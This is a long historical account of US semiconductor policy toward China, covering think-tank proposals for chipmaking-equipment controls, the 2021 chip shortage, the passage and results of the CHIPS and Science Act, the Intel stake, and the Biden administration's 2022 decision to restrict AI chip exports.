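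Buchanan did this the same month in an article for *Foreign Affairs*, which the magazine Majalla later republished as *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*. He argued that policymakers paid attention to data and algorithms, where China did well, but neglected computing power, where it was weak. China imported 84 per cent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced inside the country. If computing power mattered as much as data and algorithms, the United States and its allies were in a better position than most people thought. Buchanan suggested that they consider restricting exports of some processors or of the equipment for making them. He preferred restricting equipment, since Chinese companies were less likely to be able to build it themselves, and he thought time to act was running out.

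### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Buchanan's paper came from CSET, which did most of the detailed work on chip controls. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to start CSET (Open Philanthropy, 2019). It filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so it was more interested in the technology's dangers than in trade with China. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* shows how unusual the sum was for this field. Later grants took the centre's total funding past $100 million, according to CSET, and critics later objected to the money's influence in Washington.

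CSET's staff could read both an equipment maker's accounts and a BIS control list, which few people in AI policy did at the time. Saif Khan worked on the chip supply chain, Carrick Flynn on export controls, and Tarun Chhabra on China and alliances. Chhabra co-wrote a February 2020 CSET report on why the United States had to work with allies to shape AI.

Their circle was small and extended to Oxford. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021), from the university's Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed the tools the US government could use on AI. Khan was a co-author, and the acknowledgements include Flynn, Matheny and Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy. People in the circle checked one another's drafts, which made them likely to share assumptions, and their assumptions about chips were largely the same.

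### Control the machines and sell the chips

Matheny gave the Commerce Department a first version of the proposal on 10 January 2019, seven weeks before Georgetown announced the centre. He was replying to BIS's 2018 notice on emerging technologies, and considered AI software, chips and chipmaking equipment (Matheny 2019).

He advised against controlling software, apart from narrow cases such as tools for censorship and mass surveillance. Software is easy to copy and hard to define in law, and restrictions on sharing it would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depended on. He also thought controls on AI chips were "not currently desirable", because most exported chips went to harmless uses and a ban would push other countries to make their own. Chipmaking equipment was different, because a few companies in a few democracies made nearly all of it and a rival could not easily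 copy it.

Matheny cited the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight as evidence about chips. In his account, export controls stopped Intel from supplying it in 2016, so Chinese engineers replaced Intel's processors with their own and built the world's fastest computer. Flynn repeated the story a year later. The story does not fit the record well, because the 2014 export refusal mainly affected a different supercomputer, Tianhe-2, and Chinese engineers had been developing the Sunway processors since the 2000s. Tianhe-2's later upgrade is a better example of a buyer replacing a banned product.

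Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, called lithography machines the primary chokepoint. This covered both ASML's EUV tools and the next best kind, argon fluoride immersion tools. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan sold immersion tools, which manufacturers used for chips between 45 and 7 nanometres. Khan classed the American and Japanese machines that deposit material, etch it and check the results as secondary chokepoints. He estimated that Chinese factories would eventually fall back to 90-nanometre chips at best if they lost all these imports, while leading AI chips were at 16 nanometres or below.

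The United States could not do this alone, since it did not make the lithography tools. Export lists already covered equipment for chips at 45 nanometres and below, but governments often granted licences to export it. Khan proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse these licences by default. If the Dutch refused to take part, the Americans and Japanese could still withhold other machines. He acknowledged that equipment makers would lose money at least in the short run, that some might move to countries without controls, and that China might retaliate. Applied Materials earned 30 per cent of its revenue in China, and ASML 15 per cent.

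In February 2020 Flynn explained why controls on chipmaking machines should come before controls on chips. If a government bans chip sales but still allows sales of the machines, the banned customer has a reason to build its own factories and can buy the equipment for them. If the government controls the machines first, a customer later cut off from chips can't buy the equipment to make its own. Flynn therefore advised against broad controls on AI chips for the time being, though he accepted narrow ones aimed at particular buyers and uses.

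Two months later, Khan and Flynn (2020) made the fullest version of the argument in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, published by the Brookings Institution with CSET. They started from the economics of chip factories. Ninety-four companies could make chips at 180 nanometres or smaller, a generation that dated from 1999. Twelve could make them at 16 nanometres, or planned to, and only three at 5. A leading factory cost more than $10 billion, so the world had room for very few, and the question was whether they would be in democracies or in China.

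China was spending heavily to get them. State support for SMIC between 2014 and 2018 equalled more than 40 per cent of its revenue, compared with roughly 1 to 3 per cent for TSMC, Intel and Samsung. But China made only about 2 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and its national chip fund had put at most $1 billion of its first $12.7 billion into equipment and materials.

Khan and Flynn wanted the three equipment-making countries to stop licensing lithography tools for 45 nanometres and below, and to refuse licences by default for other machines whose supply they dominated. The tools already in China would wear out, particularly if foreign engineers could no longer repair them. China's share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent. Measured in transistors instead of silicon wafers, to adjust for quality, its share would fall from 3 to 0.2 per cent.

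Khan and Flynn argued that global demand for chips would stay the same, so factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would expand and buy the equipment makers' products. These countries would continue exporting chips to China for peaceful commercial use, but not to its military or surveillance agencies. Chinese companies would have little reason to pay for worse domestic chips, and the United States could still tighten the terms later. In a footnote, Khan and Flynn added that controls on chips might be inadvisable until the equipment controls had succeeded.

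The proposal was severe because manufacturers at 45 nanometres make many ordinary chips unrelated to AI, and Khan and Flynn expected Chinese factories at that level to face closure. The restriction Commerce placed on SMIC eight months later applied at 10 nanometres and below.

The researchers' argument about substitution also seems weak. They feared that a ban on chips would lead China to make substitutes, but did not have the same fear about a ban on chipmaking machines. Flynn cited as evidence that existing controls on the machines had not prompted much substitution. But under those controls China could usually get licences for machines a generation or two behind the best, so it had little reason to make its own. The difficulty of the engineering was better support for the claim, but Khan admitted he did not know how long a determined Chinese effort would take to acquire the necessary know-how.

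In January 2021, the month Joe Biden became president, Khan restated the programme in CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. The aim was still to keep China dependent on imports of advanced chips, and he set out some policies to "protect" the allies' position and others to "promote" it.

### Contemporary doubters

CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), published the same month as the Brookings paper, also called on democracies to rethink their exports of advanced technology, with chips as its main example. But there was no consensus in 2020. Layton (2020), in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, divided participants in the debate over chipmaking equipment into those who wanted no restrictions, those who wanted a balance, and those who wanted to separate the American and Chinese technology industries. Khan and Flynn do not fit neatly into any of these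 groups, because they wanted to cut off China's access to the equipment but continue the trade in chips.

In May 2020, CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* gave one of the clearer statements of doubt, predicting that overly broad restrictions would harm the United States more than China. It also predicted that China would eventually become a chip producer after decades of investment, as Japan and South Korea had, and that the Chinese government would not let Huawei collapse. The prediction about Huawei was right. The prediction that China would become a chip producer was compatible with CSET's position, because CSIS was writing about basic chips and the disagreement was over advanced ones.

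The doubters and the proponents mostly agreed about AI software. *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, urged the government to review how its past technology controls had worked before it wrote any for AI. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), in their *War on the Rocks* article *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, asked what technological leadership meant for a technology like AI, when Washington was starting to treat it as a strategic asset.

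### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to study how the United States should develop AI for national security and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, who had signed the Project Maven memo, was vice-chair. Matheny was also a member, so the Commission and CSET did not reach their conclusions independently.

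In March 2021 the Commission delivered its final report of about 750 pages to Congress and the president. It recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips. GAO had found officials pursuing the same gap in 2001, but the Commission wanted it specifically because of AI and had a plan for getting allies to help.

The Commission's plan was close to Khan's. American diplomats would persuade the Dutch and Japanese to deny export licences by default for EUV and immersion lithography tools bound for China. The commissioners judged chips at 16 nanometres and below to be the most useful for AI and expected the policy to constrain Chinese production of them. The law firm MassPoint quotes the Commission as wanting controls that protect American and allied hardware advantages, above all in chipmaking equipment. The commissioners recommended targeted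 controls on the use of AI chips in human rights abuses rather than a general ban on the chips.

Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the Commission were the two most influential institutions outside the government in developing these policies. By the end of 2021 several of their researchers had jobs in the Biden administration.

### How the forecasts held up

The researchers were right on the most important point, that developers would need enormous amounts of computing power and governments would fight over it. According to ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said in late 2025 that many of the hypotheses he held but could not prove when he entered the White House in 2021 had come true. He is hardly a neutral judge, but the size of today's data centres supports his claim.

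The researchers were also right that chipmaking equipment was the chokepoint. Khan and Flynn expected the Dutch ban on EUV exports to hold Chinese factories at about 7 nanometres for the foreseeable future, and SMIC had reached that level by 2023. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that equipment controls have significantly set back Chinese AI chipmaking. Khan also predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, a period that runs until the end of 2029. He estimated that stricter controls would push Chinese factories back to 90 nanometres, but this is untested because the three governments never imposed them.

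Khan was also right that Washington would need the Netherlands and Japan, and both governments agreed in January 2023 to follow the American lead. His warning about retaliation was vague but correct, as China's ban on gallium exports showed. He and Flynn hoped that democracies in general would benefit. Taiwan and South Korea have done well in manufacturing, but most allies have little AI computing power of their own. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seemed to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana.

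#### Banning the chips

The forecasts were less accurate about what the US government would do. In October 2022 it restricted AI chips and chipmaking equipment on the same day, although Matheny, Flynn and Khan had all advised leaving the chips alone until the equipment controls had worked. Buchanan had come closest to the eventual policy by listing processors as a possible target. The ban does not show that the advice to wait was wrong, because circumstances had changed, and some of the same people helped write the new policy. But the researchers had not recommended a general limit on chips, so their papers from these years contain no detailed proposal for where to set one. Officials' first limit allowed Nvidia to sell China slightly slower chips that were nearly as good for training, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

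#### Smuggling

Matheny and Flynn considered smuggling, but only of software and chipmaking machines. They argued that lithography tools are too large, fragile and rare for anyone to steal or divert unnoticed, which still seems right. But a chip fits in a pocket, and neither discussed what would happen if a Chinese buyer got one through a third country. This left a gap in Flynn and Khan's proposal to sell chips to Chinese companies while keeping them from the Chinese military, which works only if someone can tell where a chip goes after the sale. The Chinese military's purchases of American AI chips in 2020 were an early sign of the problem.

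#### Chinese substitutes

The researchers expected chip controls to encourage Chinese substitutes, and opponents of the controls now say this has happened. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) argued that blocking Nvidia's H20 chip would speed up China's efforts to supply itself, and pointed to the progress of Huawei's Ascend line. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, which calls for a complete ban, describes Chinese output of AI chips as severely constrained and at least a generation behind. Both organisations are advocates, but their claims are compatible, because the chip ban gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei while the equipment controls limited how much Huawei could make. Flynn predicted roughly this in 2020, when he wrote that chip controls would be effective only if equipment controls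 came early.

Some Chinese experts also doubted that the country could replace everything it imported. Wei Shaojun, a leading adviser to the Chinese chip industry, warned in late 2020 that enthusiasm for making everything in China was "getting too hot", according to American Affairs.

#### Efficient models

Hwang deserves the most credit here, since he had warned in 2018 that a shortage of chips might drive research into doing without them. The OpenAI researchers had also listed some evidence for this in an appendix. The original 2017 transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had needed only 0.089 petaflop/s-days of computing, roughly a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used. CSET's early papers on export controls included little about this possibility, but CSET later concluded that the growth in computing OpenAI had measured was unsustainable and that AI could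 not progress over the next decade by adding computing power alone.

Chinese companies now release cheap and capable models, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the United States would still stay dominant as long as it controlled the data centres, servers and cables that AI depends on. That may be true, since American developers can use the same efficient methods and have more chips to run them on.

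#### A reversal in Washington

Khan considered that the Dutch might refuse to cooperate, that companies might relocate and that China might retaliate. None of these papers discussed the possibility that a US president might impose controls and then lift them as part of a deal, although Trump had done that with ZTE in 2018. In 2025 he let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue for the US government.

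That policy broadly resembles what Khan and Flynn had recommended five years earlier, which was to sell China chips but not the machines to make them. However, they recommended selling the chips only after the equipment controls had succeeded, and never to the Chinese military. The Trump administration relaxed the chip ban while SMIC was still buying foreign machines, and it had no reliable way of knowing who would end up using the chips.

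## The chip shortage and the CHIPS Act, 2021–2022

A few researchers were writing about chips and AI, but most members of Congress took up the issue of chips because carmakers could not get enough of them.

### The shortage

In spring 2020, carmakers expected the pandemic to ruin sales and cancelled many of their chip orders. Foundries gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics, which people working from home were buying in large numbers. Car sales recovered within months, but by then the foundries had committed the capacity to other customers, and a new chip factory usually takes two to four years to build. Most of the missing chips were simple ones that foundries make on older equipment. They control things like windows and brakes, and a carmaker missing even one may be unable to finish the car.

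Ford said in April 2021 that it expected to lose about half of its planned second-quarter production, according to The Stack. In September, AlixPartners' *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021) forecast that the industry would make 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year, about twice the consulting firm's May forecast. Officials later used the 7.7 million figure in Congress, but it was probably too low. S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is mostly over for the auto industry* (2023) compared carmakers' announcements with their production plans and put the loss at more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021 and another 3 million in 2022.

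The Commerce Department estimated that the shortage cost the United States $240 billion in output in 2021. It also attributed a third of that year's elevated core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to the resulting rise in car prices. Commerce surveyed more than 150 companies that autumn and found that the median stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five, so little that a manufacturer would have to stop work if a supplier closed for a week.

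### Biden's order and the wafer

On 24 February 2021, five weeks after taking office, President Joe Biden ordered a 100-day review of the supply chains for semiconductors, critical minerals, medicines and advanced batteries. The White House's *Remarks by President Biden at Signing of an Executive Order* (2021) records that he held up a chip and called it a "21st century horseshoe nail", after the proverb in which a kingdom falls for want of a nail. He compared the chip shortage to the shortage of masks and gowns early in the pandemic and asked for $37 billion for American chipmaking, but did not mention AI.

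On 12 April the White House held a video meeting with executives from 19 companies, including General Motors, Ford, Alphabet and Samsung. Biden joined for about six minutes. He held up a silicon wafer, the disc from which manufacturers cut chips, and said "This is infrastructure", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden at a Virtual CEO Summit* (2021). By then he was asking for $50 billion. He talked mostly about jobs, factories and research, and again did not mention AI. He raised China by quoting a letter from 23 senators and 42 House members, who warned that the Chinese Communist Party planned to dominate the supply chain.

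Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, attended with Brian Deese, the president's chief economic aide, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary (Shepherd, 2021, *Pool Reports of April 12, 2021*). The White House was already treating a shortage of car parts as partly a security matter.

### Taiwan

The shortage had mostly ended by 2023 as factories caught up with demand, but dependence on Taiwan was a longer-term problem. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The Department of Commerce's *Analysis for CHIPS Act and BIA Briefing* reported that Asia made more than 70 per cent of the world's chips, including all of the most advanced ones. The American share had fallen from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent. Commerce argued that the damage from the shortage would "pale in comparison" to that from losing access to foreign chips altogether.

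Officials made this case to Congress several times in 2022. On 6 April, Sullivan, Raimondo and Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks briefed members of both parties, according to the White House's *Readout of Congressional Briefing on National Security Impact of Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2022). Russia had invaded Ukraine six weeks earlier, and the Commerce Department noted in its analysis that the Javelin anti-tank missiles America was sending there needed advanced chips.

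The best-known briefing took place on 13 July in a secure room at the Capitol. TIME's *How a Closed-Door National Security Briefing Convinced Senators* (2022) reported that about 60 senators came, half from each party, and asked 30 to 40 questions in nearly two hours. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, described what might happen if China annexed Taiwan. Hicks told the senators that companies in Asia test and package 98 per cent of the chips the Defense Department buys. Raimondo said this figure was one of the things that struck them most. It covers only testing and packaging, and all of Asia, so it does not show how many of the military's chips are made in Taiwan.

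The Defense Department buys only 1 to 2 per cent of the chips sold in the United States, and for more than a decade it had relied on one American foundry for its secure, leading-edge chips. A much smaller programme might have met the department's needs. The case for spending tens of billions of dollars was that a war over Taiwan would also cut off chips to the rest of the economy.

Raimondo and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin wrote to congressional leaders on the day of the July briefing. They mentioned AI once, in a list with wireless technology and biotechnology (Department of Commerce, 2022).

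### From bill to law

Congress began working on chip subsidies before the shortage became news. In June 2020 John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the first bill with two House colleagues. Congress included a version of it in the annual defence law, which took effect on 1 January 2021, but provided no money for it (Thomas 2022, *Long-Awaited ‘CHIPS and Science Act’ Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama*).

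Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, then attached the funding to a larger bill on science and competition with China. That bill was more closely connected to AI because it grew out of Schumer's 2019 proposal to spend $100 billion on research into strategic technologies, including AI. Combining the two delayed the chip money, because the Senate and House passed different versions of the bill and negotiators had their hardest disputes over trade and foreign policy.

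On 30 June 2022 Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, threatened to block the bill unless Democrats dropped a separate package of climate and tax measures. Raimondo urged Congress to "cleave off" the chip money and pass it alone, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2022). She warned that companies were choosing sites that summer and that GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese firm, would build a planned factory in Texas only if Congress acted before its August break. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who had voted for the earlier Senate bill, did not believe the deadline was real. He said Congress could put the chip money into another bill later in the year, according to Freking's *Democrats stress national security as computer chips bill stalls* (2022).

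Raimondo later called the July briefing one of the turning points. But McConnell's objection also no longer applied after Joe Manchin, a Democrat whose vote the climate package needed, appeared to abandon the package that month. Raimondo persuaded two former Trump officials to call Republicans: Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, and Mike Pompeo, who as secretary of state had lobbied the Dutch over ASML. McConnell said Pompeo had convinced him. The security argument probably gave Republicans a reason to support a subsidy, but without Manchin's retreat there might not have been a vote in July.

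The Senate passed the bill on 27 July by 64 votes to 33, with 17 Republicans in favour. Hours later Manchin and Schumer announced that they had agreed on a climate package after all. In response, House Republican leaders pressed their members to vote against the chip bill. The bill passed the House the next day by 243 to 187, with 24 Republican votes, and Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August.

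### The money and the conditions

The act provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a Congressional Research Service report (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023). Of this, $39 billion was for building and equipping factories in the United States and $11 billion was for research and development. The rest was for defence, training and work with allies. Companies could also claim a 25 per cent tax credit on investment in factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment. The Congressional Budget Office expected the credit to cost $24.5 billion over five years. The $280 billion total often given in news reports included about $170 billion for scientific research, most of which later Congresses would have to fund.

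Commerce expected grants to cover 5 to 15 per cent of a project's cost. A company building a $20 billion factory could hope for $1 billion to $3 billion in grants and up to $5 billion from the tax credit. Commerce planned to spend about $28 billion on factories for the most advanced processors and memory, and about $10 billion on everything else, including the older chips that carmakers had run short of. The shortage had helped win support for the act, but most of the factory money went toward reducing dependence on Taiwan and South Korea.

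A company that took a grant could not expand its production of chips more advanced than 28 nanometres in China for ten years, even with its own money. The Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails* set out the details in September 2023. A company could not add space to an advanced factory in China if that raised the factory's capacity by more than 5 per cent, or 10 per cent for a factory making older chips. Commerce could take back the whole grant from a company that broke the rules. The conditions mattered most to TSMC and Samsung, which both took grants and had factories in China. The administration was also preparing export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment during these months.

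### Why Sullivan was involved

National security advisers usually leave factory subsidies to economic officials, but Sullivan said in *Jake Sullivan*, Schneider's interview for ChinaTalk, that he had to be "an advocate, a designer, and to a certain extent an implementer" of industrial policy at home. He thought American power depended on the country's industry and technology as well as its armed forces, and that competition with China would be decided partly by what each country could manufacture. He worked hardest on industrial policy in his first two years, and set up a new NSC directorate for technology and national security.

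Sullivan, one of the act's main advocates, also acknowledged that the United States, for all its wealth, struggled to direct capital toward national security. He cited a chip factory in Arizona as an example of the many obstacles builders faced. He called for a rigorous study of which industrial policies work, because economists had long treated the subject as unacceptable and there was little research. The administration had committed $39 billion to factories without much evidence about how best to spend it.

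Andrew Elrod, a writer cited by Phenomenal World, gives a more political explanation for the security argument. He argues that Biden turned to rivalry with China to justify public spending after much of his social programme failed in Congress. This fits how officials promoted the act in 2022, but it explains less well why they wanted it, since Biden had asked for the chip money in February 2021, before the social programme collapsed. Local interests mattered too, and Thomas noted that some Republicans dropped their party's usual opposition to subsidies partly because they expected new factories in states such as Texas and Ohio.

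### Objections and results

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, voted against the act with 32 Republicans. He objected to giving public money to highly profitable companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Pass the CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022) answered that the American share of production had fallen largely because other governments paid companies to build elsewhere. Raimondo and Austin listed sums on offer, including $30 billion in India and $30 billion to $50 billion in Europe.

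This is a good reason for some subsidy, but it does not show that a particular grant changed a company's plans. By the time officials briefed Congress in April 2022, chip companies had announced nearly $80 billion of American investment. TSMC had announced its Arizona factory in May 2020, and Intel its $20 billion project in Ohio in January 2022. Congress had already created the grant programme, so some of these companies were probably counting on the money, and nobody can say how much they would have built without it.

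Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, said supporters had to show how the subsidies would achieve their aims. The results so far are mixed. By March 2024 analysts had linked the act to between 25 and 50 potential projects worth $160 billion to $200 billion, according to doc.surf's *CHIPS and Science Act*, but slow grants and a shortage of skilled workers were delaying them. After delays, TSMC started volume production in Arizona in late 2024 using a 4-nanometre process. Two years earlier no factory in the United States had made chips that advanced. GlobalWafers opened its Texas plant in May 2025. Samsung pushed back its new Texas factory from 2024 to 2026, and in February 2025 Intel postponed the opening of its first Ohio factory from 2025 to 2030 or 2031.

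The Arizona factory has reduced dependence on Taiwan less than its output suggests. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made there for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, but TSMC did the advanced packaging for those chips in Taiwan. Amkor, an American packaging company, began building a plant in Arizona that month and planned to start production in 2028. Until plants like it open, a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of even those AI chips whose wafers are made in Arizona.

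In *Chips, China and Choke Points*, Steinfeld also objected that export controls could undo some of the subsidies' benefits by reducing American chip companies' sales in China and encouraging Chinese substitutes.

### The Intel stake

Intel won the largest award under the act, up to $7.9 billion, but by mid-2025 it had received only $2.2 billion and was losing money. President Donald Trump disliked the act, and in August 2025 his administration turned $5.7 billion of Intel's unpaid grants, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips, into 433.3 million Intel shares, or just under 10 per cent of the company. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Filings in a shareholder's lawsuit suggest that officials told Intel the stake was not negotiable, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*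 (2026).

The government's stake in Intel has done well on paper. Phillips (2026) calculated in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* that the shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November, well over twice the $8.9 billion the government had put in. This partly answers the complaint that the government was giving money away, and Sanders supported the deal. But a higher share price does not mean that American factories are making more chips. The government also gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid or to share in the profits from it, which left it with less power to make Intel build factories.

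Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, objected that the Intel stake had grown into a large and risky portfolio. By July 2026 the administration had made 30 such investments worth about $26.7 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *美国政府267亿投30家公司 英特尔持股已值420亿* (2026). The investments were not subject to the special congressional oversight that applied to the 2008 bailouts. The Intel stake also creates a conflict of interest, because the Commerce Department holds shares in a company whose exports to China it licenses.

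## The decision to cut China off from AI chips, 2021–2022

While Congress argued over subsidies for chip factories, a small group of White House officials planned to restrict the chips and chipmaking machines that China could buy. They worked mostly in secret, and most of what outsiders know comes from the officials' later recollections. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for its 2025 account. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* (August 2025) drew on more than ten former officials and policy experts. Chivvis and Hsia (2026) did further interviews for *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, a history published by the Carnegie Endowment.

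Many of these people stayed anonymous. By the time the accounts appeared, ChatGPT had made AI famous and President Donald Trump had begun to loosen the policy, so the officials had reason to present it as far-sighted. Some also have a stake in the subject. Tarun Chhabra, whom several of them describe as the policy's main architect, now heads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

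### A new White House office

On 8 January 2021, twelve days before the inauguration, the Biden-Harris Transition's *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members* (2021) named Chhabra senior director for technology and national security on the NSC staff. Chhabra came from CSET but had worked on the NSC staff under Obama and knew how its meetings ran.

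The technology and national security directorate was new; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, told Schneider that the administration had created it "from whole cloth". A directorate is a small team on the NSC staff that covers one subject and convenes the relevant departments. The technology directorate's staff also held posts in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A separate directorate for international economics kept responsibility for sanctions and the review of foreign takeovers.

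Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, oversaw technology policy across both offices. Chris McGuire, a State Department official who had led research for the National Security Commission on AI, joined Chhabra's team. Two more CSET researchers, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan, also worked on AI policy in the White House. In February 2021 the NSC's spokesperson listed Chhabra's team among those that would work on China, according to Axios' *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* (2021).

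Until then, the specialists who understood chips had mostly worked in the departments. Now some of the NSC staff who called the meetings knew the supply chain in detail and had arrived with a policy. This made the process faster, but NSC staff are also supposed to present the departments' views to the president fairly. Sullivan told Schneider that he had tried to combine the styles of two predecessors, Brent Scowcroft, who was an honest broker, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, who had his own theory of geopolitics. On chips, his staff seem to have been closer to Brzezinski. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that they took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

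### From machines to chips

Work on restricting chipmaking equipment began during the transition, according to WIRED. It followed the CSET researchers' plan to keep China dependent by continuing to sell it chips but denying it the machines to make them.

This plan was weak because a dependent customer could still buy many chips. A Chinese company with enough money could order as many of Nvidia's best chips as an American company could, and would run short of computing power only if Washington later stopped the sales. During 2021, some officials concluded that Washington should stop the sales immediately.

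Their main reason was that they expected a small restriction early on to have a large effect later. According to the Carnegie Endowment history, the technology directorate assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power. If computing power keeps doubling every six months, the rate researchers have measured since 2010, a developer whose supply stays the same for two years will end up with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power. No one knew in 2021 how much better the rival's models would be, and specialists were still debating the potential of large language models.

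Some officials also thought AI was near a turning point. They worried that a powerful system could help design even more capable ones, and that the first country to build one might extend its lead until others could not catch up. A few were thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people in every intellectual field. Sullivan said in a 2026 interview with The Wire China that even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything". The staff had informal contacts at the leading AI laboratories, so they may have known more than the public. They could not have been sure, and WIRED's sources treated the uncertainty as a reason to act.

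By summer 2021 the directorate had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, which the cabinet secretaries approved. Chhabra and McGuire worked with the international economics staff to identify the chokepoints in the supply chain and the legal means of using them. To restrict sales by foreign companies, they chose the foreign direct product rule, which the Trump administration had used against Huawei. A first plan was ready by the end of 2021.

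U.S. officials used part of the plan for China on Russia first. At a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China, according to two people who spoke to The Wire China. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia.

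### A divided cabinet

Former officials told The Wire China that President Joe Biden had instructed his team to "use a scalpel" and "be surgical" with the chip controls. Four people recalled him saying "Go for the jugular" about economic and technological competition with China more broadly. The two instructions are compatible, since a narrow control can do great damage, but they left the staff a lot of room to decide what Biden wanted.

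Accounts differ on when Biden decided. The Wire China reports that he had approved the controls by early 2022, while the Carnegie Endowment describes high-level arguments that delayed them until October. He probably approved the idea early and left the details and timing open.

The departments agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go. Defense, State and Energy sided with the NSC staff. Commerce, the US Trade Representative and above all the Treasury were more doubtful. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought that China would catch up whatever Washington did, and that the United States would have some leverage in later negotiations over AI if China did so using American technology. They expected that cutting China off would lead it to build its own industry, which might leave it almost as capable and less dependent. Commerce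 Secretary Gina Raimondo shared much of this view. Late in Biden's term, according to WIRED, she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and described export controls as speed bumps.

Biden sided with the NSC staff. According to Carnegie, he thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. Yellen later complained to The Wire China that she had been cut out of presidential decisions on economic issues with China. Sullivan replied that the Treasury had "an important voice at the table" on technology controls, though its views did not always prevail.

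The White House still needed Commerce, because BIS would write and enforce the rule. In 2021 Raimondo had recruited Alan Estevez, a Pentagon veteran of more than three decades, to head BIS. Soon after he took office in spring 2022, Chhabra and Matheny invited him to breakfast and told him they were planning something big and would need his help. Estevez told WIRED that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while Commerce wanted a more tailored rule. He said he and Chhabra "argued all the time" about the scope of the restrictions, but not about whether to have any.

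The doubters did get a slower and more cautious start. Officials planned to revise the controls about once a year instead of settling everything at once. Carnegie also attributes the delay to industry lobbying, but this is harder to reconcile with the secrecy, since The Wire China reports that the 2022 controls caught Nvidia off guard. Much of Nvidia's lobbying, which one NSC official called a "scorched-earth campaign", probably came after August 2022.

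### The Situation Room exercise

In 2022 Sullivan also started a planning exercise on what the government should do if AGI arrived, which he described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025). Officials met in the Situation Room and tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do in an AI race, "playing them against each other" under different circumstances. Sullivan names Defense, State, Energy, Commerce, the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as participants. He doesn't mention the Treasury, the most sceptical department, but his list may be incomplete.

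The purpose, the place and these participants are public. The details and results are still classified, and Sullivan would not tell TIME how the exercise ended. He also has not said which month it took place, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the October rule.

In a January 2026 interview for The Verge, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Tina Nguyen asked Sullivan whether officials had considered a case in which private interests won out over the government. He answered, "I confess that we did not factor in the possibility" of the United States rolling back its own controls. Officials had assumed in their scenarios that the export control policy would continue, which suggests that they used the exercise to explore what might happen under the controls, not to test whether to have them.

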